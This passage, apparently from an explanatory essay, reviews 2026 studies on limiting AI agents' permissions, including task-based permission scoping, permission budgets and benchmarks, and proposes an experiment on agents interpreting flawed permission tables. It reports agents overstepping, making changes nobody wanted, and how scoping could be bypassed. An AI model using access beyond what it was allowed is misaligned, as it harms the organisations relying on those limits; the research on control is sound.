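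Claude, by contrast, scored low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and stopped to report them. This counts as an incomplete task on the test, though many offices would prefer an error report to an unexpected change in their database.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose, but haven't tested, giving the agent a limited budget for extra permissions. More powerful permissions would use more of the budget, and the agent could give back permissions it no longer needed.

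### Computing permissions from the role, the policy and the task

Instead of relying on the agent's choices, an organisation can take away the permissions a task doesn't need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that does this before the agent starts. It grants a permission only if three sources agree:

- The role limit contains everything the user's department may ever need.
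- A small language model reads the task and predicts which permissions it requires.
- A set of prohibitions, which Noyan derived from the company's written policy, rules out risky combinations such as reading a database and sending external email. Departments whose work requires a combination are exempt.

The test used 600 written tasks from an invented company with 15 types of permission, with 100 tasks held back for the final evaluation. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight each part of the system removed, compared with giving every agent every permission. The role limits alone removed 27.9%, and the full system removed 84.4%.

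In this company, the wording of a task was a much better guide to the access it needed than the department's role was. But 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should keep this figure below 10%, and no version met that target.

The 84.4% figure also includes credit for removing permissions that a task needs. The task model alone reached 84.2%, and adding the role limits raised this to 84.4% by removing one needed permission from each of two tasks.

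The prohibitions made no difference while the task model was working. To see what would happen if an attacker got past the task model, Noyan applied the prohibitions directly to the role limits. In three departments, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one half of the forbidden combination but failed because the department's role contained both. Noyan suggests checking the combinations while the agent works, so that it loses access only when it tries to use both halves.

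No agent carried out these tasks, so the study doesn't show how one would respond to a missing permission. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

### Obeying a correct rule and interpreting a flawed one

In SudoBench, the access rules are correct by definition. At Noyan's company, a written policy supplies both the prohibitions and the right answers. These studies therefore show how well an agent or a filter follows a sound rule, not a flawed one like the payments office's table, which contains two over-grants.

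AuthorizationBench comes closer, because its agents can do things that nobody wants them to do, much as Ben's account can still change bank details. But it gives them no table to interpret, so when an agent oversteps, the result doesn't show whether it took its access as a sign of approval or never considered whether anyone approved.

Parkinson and colleagues tested faulty information by replacing 30% of the tool costs with random numbers. The labels still reduced violations by 15 and 11 percentage points on two small models, compared with 13 and 16 points for accurate labels. With only 100 scenarios, these differences could be due to chance. The errors were also random, unlike Ben's and Fay's leftover permissions.

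A better experiment would vary the permission table and what the organisation wants independently. Suppose Ben's agent has to correct a supplier's account number, and a colleague has already confirmed the new number by phone.

| | The office wants Ben to make such changes | The office doesn't want him to |
|---|---|---|
| The table allows it | Ben took over supplier records last month | The permission is left over from a one-off job |
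| The table doesn't allow it | Ben took over supplier records, but nobody updated the table | Ben is an ordinary clerk |

The agent should make the change in the top-left case, report the missing permission in the bottom-left case, and leave the change to Dee in the other two. Some versions of each case would include a clue, such as a dated email about Ben's duties. Without such a clue, the two cases in each row look identical to the agent, so it should ask.

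The researchers would randomly give each agent no table, a correct table or a table with errors. The errors should resemble real ones, such as permissions that survive a change of job. The researchers would also tell some agents how common errors are. A grant is stronger evidence when over-grants are rare, so an agent that was equally confident at every error rate would be ignoring the quality of its evidence.

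This part of the experiment concerns only what Ben may do. Testing whether a table also helps an agent work out what the office wants done requires an ambiguous instruction, such as "clear the overdue invoices". Someone in Dee's position would write down in advance whether that means entering the missing invoices or finding out why the others are stuck. If permissions are evidence of purpose, agents with a table should choose the right meaning more often than agents without one, even if the table has a few errors. If permissions only set limits, the table should reduce forbidden actions but not improve the choice between permitted ones.

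Making Dee unreachable in a random half of the runs would also show whether asking her prevents overstepping, which AuthorizationBench couldn't establish. About 200 separate scenarios per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 20% to 10%. The scenarios could come from real access reviews, as long as the people responsible give their answers before they see what the agent did, since they might otherwise simply approve it.
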